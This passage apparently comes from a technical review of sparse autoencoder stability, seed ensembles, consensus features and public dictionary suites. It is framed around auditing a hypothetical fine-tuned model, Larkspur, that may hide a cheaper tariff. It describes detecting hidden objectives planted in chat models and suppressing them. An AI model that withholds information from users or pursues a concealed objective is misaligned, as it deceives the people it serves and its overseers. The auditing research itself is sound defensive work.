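Ordered SAEs raise a similar concern about coverage. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 features, their leading features agreed better between seeds than those of a Matryoshka SAE with random cutoffs, but the advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. The Matryoshka design is also a fairly weak baseline. In the tests for *Beyond SAEs*, it had a matched cosine of 0.62 on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.74 for TopK. Team A's feature is probably rare, so it would tend to come late in the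 order, where agreement is worst.

### Agreement that comes from the method

A method can make runs agree without finding anything about the model. An auditor who used single neurons instead of learned features would get the same directions every time, because nothing is trained, but individual neurons would still respond to unrelated concepts. Likewise, when researchers restrict what an SAE can learn, some of the added agreement may come from the restriction itself.

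Brzozowski and Chung trace the stability of archetypal SAEs to the initialisation and to the metric, and the work published by Fel and colleagues gives grounds for both objections. Fel and colleagues' pseudocode starts $\mathbf{W}$ as an identity matrix and $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ at zero, so the initial directions are the first cluster centres in the list. If two runs share the same list, their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The reported stability of 0.927 could then partly reflect how little training moved the directions. Starting each run from a different random selection of centres would test this.

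The metric is a problem because the directions within an archetypal dictionary resemble one another. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank, a measure of how widely the directions spread, of 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 141.6 for TopK. By the usual definition of stable rank, a single axis accounts for about 17% of the archetypal directions' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Two unrelated archetypal directions are therefore more likely to have a high cosine similarity, and a fair random baseline would have to be equally concentrated.

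*Beyond SAEs* shows that near-duplicates within a dictionary can also raise the score. Without its penalty on similar directions, ConSDL reached a matched cosine of 0.84 on Pythia 160M, but about 3,200 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates. Removing features whose cosine with another feature exceeded 0.6 lowered the score to 0.79. The full method scored 0.81 with no duplicates, so the higher-scoring version had the worse dictionary. The researchers left archetypal SAEs out of the comparison because they could not train them stably enough.

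None of this proves that archetypal features are artefacts. Fel and colleagues built twelve sets of four-object collages and checked whether single features could detect individual objects. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, 0.81 for TopK and 0.77 for plain clustering, so the cluster centres alone do not explain the result. This is better evidence of validity than the stability score, but Fel and colleagues did not test language models.

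Runs can also agree with one another more closely than they match the true directions. Wang and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known directions and trained ten SAEs of each design. Standard TopK runs had a matched cosine of 0.57 with each other and 0.48 with the true directions. For ordered SAEs, the figures were 0.66 with each other and 0.81 with the true directions. Agreement between runs showed only a modest advantage for the ordered design, which recovered the true directions far more accurately.

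Some evidence suggests that agreement among seeds is a sign of having recovered the true dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* reports a correlation of 0.90 between agreement and recovery across its artificial datasets. However, all of that data consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not have that structure.

Tests on real language models show little gain beyond the agreement itself. One common test measures how well one or a few features predict a known property of a text. On Pythia 160M, ConSDL scored 0.73 with one feature and 0.78 with five, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues report 0.907 for iSAE and 0.909 for TopK on a similar test. The more consistent dictionaries were therefore about as informative as the standard ones. That is a reasonable result for a method meant to improve reproducibility, but it gives no reason to think that their features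 are closer to the model's own.

For Larkspur, both teams could train with ConSDL and check whether the "withholding information" feature appears with both seeds. If it does, and ablating it changes the replies both times, a second run supports Team A's verdict. If the feature is missing from both dictionaries, the teams will agree on "no", but they will have to check whether the new training method removed the feature Team A found.

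## Ensembles across seeds and consensus features

Each Larkspur team could keep its ordinary training method but train several dictionaries instead of one and look for features that recur. If Team A's "withholding information" feature turned up in most of its own dictionaries and most of Team B's, the seed would no longer be a good explanation for their disagreement.

### From several runs to one list

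A team builds a list of consensus features in five steps:

1. Train $n$ dictionaries that differ only in their seeds.
2. Match the features of each dictionary with those of the others, usually by decoder cosine.
3. Estimate each feature's reappearance probability as the share of runs that contain a match.
4. Keep the features whose share reaches a cut-off, such as three runs in five.
5. Merge near-copies, because a feature that recurs in four runs is on the list four times.

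The result of merging can depend on the order in which features are processed. Gerasimov and colleagues add features to a pool one at a time, and only if their cosine with every feature already there is below 0.7. For example, three runs might contain features at 0, 40 and 80 degrees in the same plane. The middle feature matches both of the others (cosine 0.77), but they don't match each other (0.17). Starting with the feature at 0 degrees leaves that feature and the one at 80 in the pool, while starting with the one at 40 leaves only that one. Two teams with identical dictionaries could therefore get different lists unless their protocol fixes the order.

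The protocol also has to specify which runs count. If Team A finds a feature in its own dictionary and includes that dictionary among the five, the feature starts with one vote. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.3 would then reach three votes 35% of the time, compared with 16% if all five runs were fresh.

A team can use an ensemble in three ways. It can pool all the features, which lowers the risk of missing one. It can keep only the consensus features, which lowers the risk of relying on a feature that one run produced by chance. Or it can work with a single dictionary and report how often the features behind each finding recur across the ensemble.

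### Pooling all the features

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways of pooling. In naive bagging, they train $J$ SAEs from different starting weights and average the rebuilt vectors:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(j)}$$

Each reconstructed vector is a weighted sum of features, so averaging the reconstructions from $J$ dictionaries gives the same output as one large SAE that contains all their features, with every activation divided by $J$. Boosting trains the second SAE on whatever the first failed to reconstruct, the third on what remains after that, and so on, then adds the outputs. Boosted SAEs have to train one after another, and the later ones depend on what the first happened to miss.

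The table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with an "expanded" SAE that has as many features as all eight together. Stability is the highest cosine similarity between a feature and any feature in four other training runs, averaged over all features. The last row shows how well removing 20 gender-related features corrects a biased classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on unbiased data.

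| Measure | Model | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Gemma 2 2B | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| | Pythia 160M | 98.7% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Stability | Gemma 2 2B | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |
| | Pythia 160M | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Bias removal | Pythia 70M | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |

Both ensembles were far more stable than the expanded SAE. They were also more stable than a single SAE of normal width, but this second comparison is misleading for naive bagging, which doesn't change how any of the dictionaries train. A feature in a single SAE is compared with the features in four other dictionaries, while a feature in an ensemble of eight is compared with those in 32. Having more candidates raises the average best cosine, even if each feature is no more reproducible than before.

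Pooling dictionaries trained from different seeds helps an auditor who wants coverage. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.3 appears in at least one of eight dictionaries 94% of the time. Two teams that each pooled eight dictionaries would both have the feature in 89% of cases, compared with 9% if each trained only one.

An ensemble with eight times as many features is more likely to contain one that separates the tariff questions from the others by accident. Near-copies also weaken ablation. Naive bagging did worse than the expanded SAE at removing bias for all four pairs of professions that Gadgil and colleagues tested, possibly because the pool contained more than 20 similar gender features and removing 20 left the rest in place. If Team A ablated one of eight near-copies in an averaged ensemble, it would subtract only about an eighth of what they contribute together. To remove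 the full contribution, the team would have to merge the copies first or ablate them as a group.

### A dictionary of the most reproducible features

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of normal size by pooling features from several GPT-2 runs. They merged the near-copies and used the same runs to estimate how likely each remaining feature was to reappear. They put the 16,384 features most likely to reappear into a new SAE and tuned it on about 2 million tokens, or 0.2% of the billion used for each source run. For comparison, they built other SAEs from the features least likely to reappear and from a random selection.

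With only four source runs, most of the selected features already had high estimated probabilities of recurring, and the share of unstable features fell further as the pool grew. But estimates from four runs are rough. A feature with a true probability of 0.7 recurs in all four 24% of the time, so a perfect score does not establish that a feature is stable.

After tuning, the SAE built from the most probable features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The SAE built from the least probable features did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. Results on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, were mixed.

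| Test | Standard TopK | Most probable features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a property of a text from one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one class without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled dictionary did slightly better on the two tests of what its features represent and worse on the two that change the model's activations. The lower two rows matter more for an audit that confirms its verdict by ablation. The differences are small and reported without error ranges, so they could be noise.

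In the same study, other methods of improving stability worsened reconstruction more than pooling did. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, reduced the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8%, but variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. Giving more weight in the loss to directions in which the activations vary little also reduced instability, but substantially worsened reconstruction. Pooling largely avoided this tradeoff, though Gerasimov and colleagues point out that it draws on several finished runs and that a single run might not achieve the same result.

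Tuning undid some of the gain. In one example, all the selected features had reappearance probabilities of roughly 0.3 or more before tuning, but some fell below that afterwards. The training loss rewards only reconstruction, so tuning apparently moved these features to directions that help rebuild the vectors even though few other runs find them. A team should measure stability again after tuning.

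These measurements compare the pooled dictionary with ordinary runs. The Larkspur teams would need to know how well two pooled dictionaries built from different sets of seeds agree, and that agreement depends partly on the cut-off.

### When voting helps

Suppose a fresh run contains a given feature with probability $p$. The feature passes a rule that requires at least $m$ of $n$ runs with probability

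$$Q = \sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Two independent ensembles agree about the feature if both keep it or both discard it, which happens with probability

$$A = Q^2 + (1-Q)^2$$

For two single runs, $Q$ is simply $p$. The table gives the results for ensembles of five.

| $p$ | Two single runs agree | Passes 3 of 5 | Two ensembles agree (3 of 5) | Passes 4 of 5 | Two ensembles agree (4 of 5) |
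|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Voting across seeds gives consistent results for features that appear in almost every run or in few. For a feature with a 75% chance of appearing in a single run, the effect depends on the cut-off. Two single runs agree on whether that feature is present with probability 0.63. Requiring it to appear in three of five runs raises agreement between ensembles to 0.81, but requiring four of five lowers it to 0.54, because the feature then passes 63% of the time, which is closer to 50% than 75% is. The four-in-five rule reduces agreement for every feature whose chance of appearing in a single run is between about 0.62 and 0.87. The three-in-five rule never reduces agreement, but it doesn't help when that chance is 0.5, and two ensembles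 then agree only half the time.

Training more seeds may not fix this quickly. For a feature at 0.75, agreement falls further to 0.50 under a rule of eight in ten, and a rule of 80 in 100 raises it only to 0.75. It is better to plot the estimates and set the cut-off where few features fall, provided the team does this before it knows which features its verdict will depend on.

High agreement can mean that both teams discard the feature. If a feature has a 0.3 probability of appearing in any given seed, two five-seed ensembles that keep features found in at least four seeds will agree on it 94% of the time, but both will keep it only 0.1% of the time.

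Features selected by a vote across runs may still have different effects on the model's output, as Li's ablation tests on vision encoders showed. The pass rate in those tests ranged from 12% for dictionaries averaging 552 active features per token to 70% for dictionaries averaging 76. Sparser dictionaries may have more interchangeable features, but the tests covered only three settings, which also differed in other ways. A stricter vote could count a run only if ablating its matched feature changes the model's output in the same way.

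### Real features that lose the vote

Consensus can discard real features that recur in few runs, which is a serious drawback for auditors. Song and colleagues found much poorer matches for rare features than for common ones, and the sign of a hidden objective may well be rare. If Team A's feature had a reappearance probability of 0.3, there would be a 70% chance that it failed the three-in-five rule in both teams' ensembles. If no other feature took its place, both teams would report that Larkspur conceals nothing, even though the feature had passed Team A's ablation test.

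Voting would also discard some of the well-labelled single-run features that Paulo and Belrose found, and not all of these rarely activate. The least active features each appeared in only one run, but a significant number of single-run features activated more often than features shared by all nine runs.

One reply is to compare subspaces instead of single features. In the earlier example of the hours on a circle, two dictionaries cover the same plane with different directions. A vote on single directions would discard all of them, even though the planes are identical. For Larkspur, each team could take the few low-stability features that respond to the tariff questions, find the space they span and ablate all of it. If both teams' ablations changed the same replies, the teams would have found the same thing in different coordinates.

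The evidence from GPT-2 concerns all the unstable features together, which occupy well over half of the model's 768 dimensions. Ablating so large a space would probably wreck the model's replies on every subject. Ablating a smaller space would be more informative, but each team would have to decide which features belong to it, and the teams may decide differently.

The other option is to keep low-stability features and report them separately. Team A could list its consensus features first, then report that another feature, "withholding information from the listener", appeared in two of ten fresh runs and that ablating it changed 18 replies. Readers could then judge the finding by the ablation, knowing that another team may not find the feature. This seems better than deleting the feature, which would prevent readers from judging it at all.

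A count of the runs in which a feature recurs should come with its uncertainty. If a feature recurs in four of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its probability of recurring is 28% to 99%. Estimating a mid-range probability to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 70 to 100 runs.

Stability scores can also reveal a failure that labels don't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for these features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A dictionary with almost no stable features therefore casts doubt on the whole audit. A low score for one feature in an otherwise stable dictionary is much less concerning, since the feature may be rare or may share its plane with others.

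### Runs that share their data

The figures for agreement between ensembles assume the same probability $p$ for both teams. That probability comes from runs that usually use the same text in the same order, so it reflects only the variation due to the starting weights. The bagging that Gadgil and colleagues use is "naive" because it doesn't give each member a different sample of the data, as classical bagging does. They wanted to isolate the effect of the starting weights and considered resampling impractical with so much data.

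The amount of training data alone can change a dictionary considerably. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that had a match in the larger run under the strict rule for encoder and decoder.

| Training vectors | BatchTopK | ReLU |
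|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million vectors, reconstruction and several other test scores were often close to those of the full run, though most features still had no match. The runs also seem to have shared a seed, because in two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. If they did share a seed, the overlap between runs with different seeds could be even lower.

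Shorter training may explain part of the effect. The paper says that the number of training steps stayed fixed but also that each selected vector was used once, and these two statements are hard to reconcile. If the smaller runs made fewer updates, their features may not have converged.

An ensemble that varies only the seed can make a team overconfident. Suppose a feature has a reappearance probability of 0.95 with Team A's text and 0.3 with Team B's. Two single runs, one from each team, would disagree about the feature 68% of the time. If each team ran five seeds and kept features that appeared in at least three, they would disagree 84% of the time, because voting makes each team's more likely result even more likely. Giving each ensemble member its own sample and order of text would include this variation in the reported probability, which would then apply to more than one data set.

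### Predicting stability from one run

Estimating a feature's stability normally requires several dictionaries, but Lim and colleagues tried to predict it from one. They fitted a logistic regression to six statistics of each feature in a single Pythia 70M dictionary to distinguish the stable features from those with no match in either of the other two runs.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen stable feature a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.869 with all six statistics, compared with 0.610 with activation frequency alone.

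| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest features | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Rise in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average activation when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Crowding is the best single predictor of the stability label, but both use the same kind of cosine, so the connection could have been purely geometric. Lim and colleagues checked this by randomly rotating the other dictionary, which keeps its features equally crowded but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance (0.501).

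An existing classifier can save a team from training extra seeds if it works on new models. The table shows how the classifier from Pythia 70M performed on other models after each statistic was rescaled to the new model's average and spread. This rescaling requires no stability labels from the new model.

| New model | Classifier from Pythia 70M | Classifier trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|
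| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

Without the rescaling, the score on GPT-2 fell to 0.414, which is worse than guessing. One statistic, the rise in reconstruction error, varied 142 times as much on GPT-2 as on Pythia 70M and outweighed the other five. The classifier also transferred poorly between dictionaries trained on different amounts of data. When fitted on dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens, it scored at most 0.697 on those trained on a billion.

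Feature labels also help predict stability. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 the labels of 100 features, half of them stable and half unstable. After seeing 100 examples marked as stable or unstable, it classified 88 of the features correctly without access to their activations or directions.

Both tests left out the hard cases. Lim and colleagues excluded features that matched in only one of the two other runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues used only features that recur in at most 5% or at least 95% of runs. These results therefore don't show how well either method would place a feature with a probability of 0.75, where the choice of cut-off matters most. The classifier's stability labels also reflect only changes of seed, so the classifier may overrate features that depend on the text.

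A team could still use such a classifier to decide which findings to check first with fresh seeds, but the classifier might not score the feature the team cares about most. Lim and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because their statistics are unreliable. If Team A's feature is active on one token in 100,000, it would have been active about 13 times in that sample, too few to be included. Team A would have to collect far more text, or train the extra dictionaries after all.

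## Released reference dictionaries: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and others

If Larkspur were built on a popular open model, Teams A and B could avoid differences between training runs by downloading a reference dictionary already trained for that model. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) hope in *Llama Scope* that open dictionaries will give researchers a "common language". But most releases are suites of hundreds of dictionaries, so two teams can use the same suite and still work with different features.

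### What the suites contain

In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of SAE dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each layer of the 2B and 9B models (2 and 9 billion parameters), it has separate dictionaries for the residual stream, the feedforward output and the output of attention, which moves information between tokens. For the 27B model, it covers only three layers. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if versions with different numbers of active features are counted separately.

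Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with two widths at four sites in each of the 32 layers. A quarter of them are transcoders, which predict a feedforward block's output from its input.

Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues, covers five sizes of Gemma 3 in both base and chat versions. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and two kinds of dictionary that span several layers. Crosscoders reconstruct the residual stream at four layers from one shared set of features. Cross-layer transcoders, available only for the two smallest models, predict the outputs of the feedforward blocks in all layers from the inputs to those blocks.

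Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models followed in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models, nearly all base versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, with weights and code promised within months. The interpretability company Goodfire has also released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than any model in the table below.

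A dash in the table marks a missing entry.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B |
| Version | Base, plus chat at three layers of 9B | Base | Base and chat | Base, except chat for Qwen3.5 27B | Chat |
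| Layers | All for 2B and 9B, three for 27B | All | All | All | All for 1.7B and 4B, nine for 8B |
| Widths | 16K to 1M | 32K and 128K | 16K to 1M | 32K to 128K | 16K and 65K (for 1.7B) |
| Training tokens | 4 to 16 billion | – | – | – | Up to about 9 billion |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 | – | – |
| Training code | – | Public | – | – | Promised |
| Training text | In-house | Public (SlimPajama) | In-house for base, public prompts for chat | In-house | Public (FineWeb-Edu) |
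| Seeds | Not given | – | Extra seeds at four layers, values not given | – | – |
| Labels | On Neuronpedia | – | On Neuronpedia | On Neuronpedia | – |

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) lists the licences of the two Gemma suites and Llama Scope. All three allow commercial use, so an audit firm could rely on any of these suites. The models are licensed separately.

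Llama Scope is so far the easiest suite to rebuild, because its training code and source text are both public. An outsider could retrain one of its dictionaries with a new seed and check whether a feature reappears. Gemma Scope's training runs would be hard to repeat even with the original text. Lieberum and colleagues had many runs read from a shared store of activation vectors, and runs of different speeds did not always get the same data or get it in the same order. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer can therefore differ in their training data as well as in width.

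Neuronpedia is a website that gives each feature its own page. On its *Qwen Scope* page, for example, users can open a feature by number or search the labels. This spares auditors much of the work of inspecting features, but they should still check the documentation. In the model card for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, by McDougall and colleagues, an example describes one of the folders as holding dictionaries for the 270M base model, which is probably text left over from another card. Auditors could detect a mix-up between model sizes from the length of the vectors, but not one between the base and chat versions of the same model.

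### What a shared dictionary settles

If two teams load the same dictionary file, they have the same directions in the same order, so "Feature 7,041" refers to the same direction in both reports. The teams can compare their counts directly, without matching features or choosing a cosine threshold. They also don't have to account for differences in starting weights or training data, although their shared dictionary still comes from one particular training run.

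Small numerical differences should rarely matter. Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma Scope at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision and found a negligible effect on how well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activation vector. A feature close to its threshold could still switch on or off for a single token, so a count of 34 questions might become 33 on another machine. That would matter only if the decision rule's cut-off separated those two counts.

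### Choosing a dictionary within a suite

Suppose the supplier had built Larkspur on Gemma 2 9B, and both teams agreed to use Gemma Scope on the residual stream at layer 28 of 42, two thirds of the way through the model. Gemma Scope has dictionaries with 16,384 and 131,072 features at that layer, each in several versions with different numbers of active features. Team A picks the smaller dictionary because its features are easier to survey, while Team B picks the larger one because it may contain rarer features. This scenario is invented.

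| | Team A (16,384 features) | Team B (131,072 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to the missing tariff | "withholding information" | "leaving out a price", "evading a question", "keeping a confidence" |
| Tariff questions above the threshold | 34 | 14, 11 and 9 |
| Best single feature reaches 20 of 100 | yes | no |

Both teams can truthfully say they used Gemma Scope on layer 28, and both may have detected the same behaviour. But Team B's dictionary splits the behaviour among three features, none of which passes the teams' rule on its own. Ablation has the same problem, because Team B would remove only one of the three features.

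A wider dictionary can also contain features that a narrower one lacks. He, Shu and colleagues found a feature in a 128K dictionary that activates only on Brexit. The most similar feature in the smaller dictionaries was a general one for historical movements. Whether an audit about Brexit finds a specific feature would therefore depend on which Llama Scope dictionary it uses. Lieberum and colleagues leave open whether wide dictionaries use most of their extra features for new concepts or for common combinations of old ones.

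Reconstruction error doesn't settle the choice of dictionary either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this error on Wikipedia text for four Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Width | Active features per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 42 | 24.5% |
| 16K | 82 | 20.6% |
| 64K | 38 | 21.3% |
| 64K | 74 | 17.7% |

The second and third dictionaries have nearly the same error, but one has four times as many features and the other has twice as many active on each token, so a team could defend choosing either. Always choosing the widest dictionary is risky. He, Wang and colleagues found that for the attention outputs of Qwen3 1.7B, a 65K dictionary preserved the model's performance less reliably than a 16K one with the same number of active features.

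For each Gemma 3 model, Gemma Scope 2 offers residual-stream dictionaries at four selected depths, in four widths and three levels of sparsity, for a total of 48 combinations. The model card generally recommends the 64K or 256K width and the medium sparsity level, with 30 to 60 active features, which narrows the choice to eight. If two teams also agree to read the model at 65% of its depth, two dictionaries remain, and an audit protocol can name one of them. The protocol should give the exact file, because "medium" covers a range. The precise number of active features is in the settings file and on Neuronpedia.

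Some models have more than one public suite, and the suites can number layers differently. *REINS-SAE*, an academic release from 2026, includes dictionaries for the base version of Qwen3.5 2B, which Qwen-Scope also covers. Qwen-Scope's overview counts layers from 1, whereas He, Wang and colleagues count from 0, so Qwen-Scope's layer 20 is their layer 19.

Teams that share a dictionary can also choose different prompts and tokens. The training data for the two Gemma suites and Llama Scope excluded the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary documents will also have had few, if any, examples of the markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply in a chat. When Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they left out the marker before the user's message because its activation vectors are unusually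 large. If Team A applies a dictionary to the words of the reply and Team B applies it to the last marker before the reply, Team B may be using it on a kind of vector that was absent from its training data.

### Fine-tuned versions

Larkspur would be a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2, and most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on the base model. Two tests suggest that dictionaries for a base model work reasonably well on its official chat version.

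Lieberum and colleagues rebuilt activation vectors from 1,024 replies by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries trained on either the base model or the chat model. The base-model dictionaries harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than the chat-model dictionaries did, but the gap in reconstruction accuracy was larger. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction.

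The dictionaries trained on the chat model were a fairly weak comparison, though, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the same documents as the base dictionaries, with chat markers added, rather than on real conversations.

He, Shu and colleagues tested 64 Llama Scope dictionaries on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using conversations between users and chatbots, and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. With one 128K dictionary in the middle of the network, the prediction loss rose by 0.162 for the base model and 0.090 for the chat model. They caution that the smaller rise may only mean that chat tasks tolerate errors better. They had trained the dictionaries on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, so they also tested them on longer documents, using the base model. Near the end of 8,192-token texts, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training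 data. This increase is small enough that the suite may still be suitable for long customer conversations.

These averages are less reassuring for an audit of Larkspur. The official chat versions were not trained to conceal anything, whereas the supplier's fine-tuning may have added a feature that affects replies about one tariff and almost nothing else. If Lieberum and colleagues are right about how fine-tuning works, a base dictionary could lack such a feature and still have good average scores.

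The teams can look for such a gap by running the dictionary on the same replies in both Larkspur and the original Gemma 2. If the reconstruction error is higher for Larkspur only when the reply leaves out the cheaper tariff, Larkspur is representing something that the dictionary misses. Equal errors would be weaker evidence that there is no gap, since missing a small feature adds little to the error.

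As a more thorough solution, the Larkspur teams could adapt a base dictionary by continuing to train it on Larkspur's replies, as McDougall and colleagues did with replies from the Gemma 3 chat models. It would be better for one party to do this once and give both teams the adapted dictionary and the original, so they can see what changed. If each team adapted its own copy, the two copies would diverge.

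### Updated models and closed models

A new generation of a model usually needs new dictionaries, because separately trained models may represent the same concept with different directions, even if they have the same architecture. Google trained Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3's activations rather than reusing the Gemma 2 dictionaries. Labels, feature numbers and thresholds from the old suite don't apply to the new one.

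Auditors may not notice that a dictionary is out of date. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for Qwen3.5 27B cover 64 layers with vectors of 5,120 numbers. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a self-trained set for a later model, also covers 64 layers and has a width of eight times 5,120, so the old dictionaries should load on the new model and return active features without an error message. Whether those features keep their meaning depends on how much the weights have changed. Teams should at least repeat the reconstruction test on the new model and check that the features they care about still activate on the right texts.

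The Qwen3.8 suite also shows that outsiders can produce dictionaries for a new open model without waiting for its developer. But it was made for work on a different problem and used 110 million tokens of coding text per layer, while Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion tokens of general text. Training data strongly affected the features that Ghosh and colleagues found, so auditors should not treat a quick replacement as equivalent to a large reference suite, especially when auditing a chat model used to discuss electricity bills.

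Outsiders have no public dictionary that they can apply to the leading closed models, such as Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's recent GPT models. He, Shu and colleagues list SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and up to 16 million for GPT-4. Publishing those SAEs would not let outsiders use them, because a dictionary needs activation vectors as input, and computing them requires the model's weights. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can train or use a dictionary for such a model.

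A developer could train a reference dictionary and run it on prompts that auditors send, returning only the feature activations. Two audit teams would then have the same features without seeing the weights. But the developer under audit would have chosen the dictionary, and the auditors could not easily check whether another width or seed would have given different results.

### Fixed features across several models

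Every suite so far belongs to one model or family. Wu and Che propose a reference feature atlas, a dictionary that covers several models at once, so that auditors can interpret its features once and reuse them for new models. It works in four steps:

1. Run a panel of $k$ models on the same text, line up their tokens and give all their activation vectors to one encoder. It produces a single sparse code, $\mathbf{z} = E(\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_k)$.
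2. Train a separate decoder $\mathbf{D}_i$ for each model, so that $\mathbf{D}_i\mathbf{z}$ approximates $\mathbf{h}_i$. Feature 500 then has a direction in every model but only one number and one label.
3. Freeze the encoder and add the new model by fitting one more decoder, $\mathbf{D}_\star$, so that $\mathbf{D}_\star\mathbf{z}$ approximates the new model's vector $\mathbf{h}_\star$.
4. Train a small SAE on the residual, the part that the atlas fails to rebuild:

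$$\mathbf{r}_\star = \mathbf{h}_\star - \mathbf{D}_\star\mathbf{z}$$

The residual should contain whatever is specific to the new model. Wu and Che tested this with five chat models from different developers. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen2.5, each with 65,536 features, then added the missing model to each.

Wu and Che also planted three hidden objectives in both models, training a small set of additional weights for each: promoting the dessert brand, defending an ancient theory of planetary motion, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the residual features by how much more strongly they activated on replies with the planted behaviour than on control replies. They compared this method with an ordinary SAE and with a crosscoder that covered Mistral and Llama.

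| Method | Average rank of the planted feature | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas with residual SAE | 1 in all six runs | Mistral and Qwen |
| Crosscoder for two models | 9, give or take 5 | Mistral |
| Ordinary SAE | 12, give or take 6 | Mistral |

Each method was run three times per model, with a different seed and set of prompts each time. The atlas result was stable, which is encouraging for auditors because a rule that keeps only the top feature, like Larkspur's, would often have missed the planted objective with the other two methods.

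The comparison may overstate what the atlas contributed. Wu and Che trained the residual SAE on the replies under investigation. For the dessert brand on Mistral, 9,991 of its 17,056 training tokens came from replies to the prompts that trigger the promotion. The other two methods used 400 million tokens for each new model. An SAE trained on little except dessert advertising and control replies has a good chance of learning a dessert feature even without an atlas. Training an ordinary SAE on the same replies would show how much the subtraction helps.

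Wu and Che then suppressed the six most informative residual directions while the models generated replies. At the highest strength, the share of replies with the planted behaviour fell from 100% to zero. Control replies didn't show the behaviour before or during suppression, so its absence doesn't show that the replies were otherwise unharmed. Wu and Che warn that such interventions can make answers generic.

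In a separate test, amplifying a few of the shared features linked to refusal raised the share of harmful requests refused from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. Features learned from the panel can therefore influence a model that wasn't used to train the atlas.

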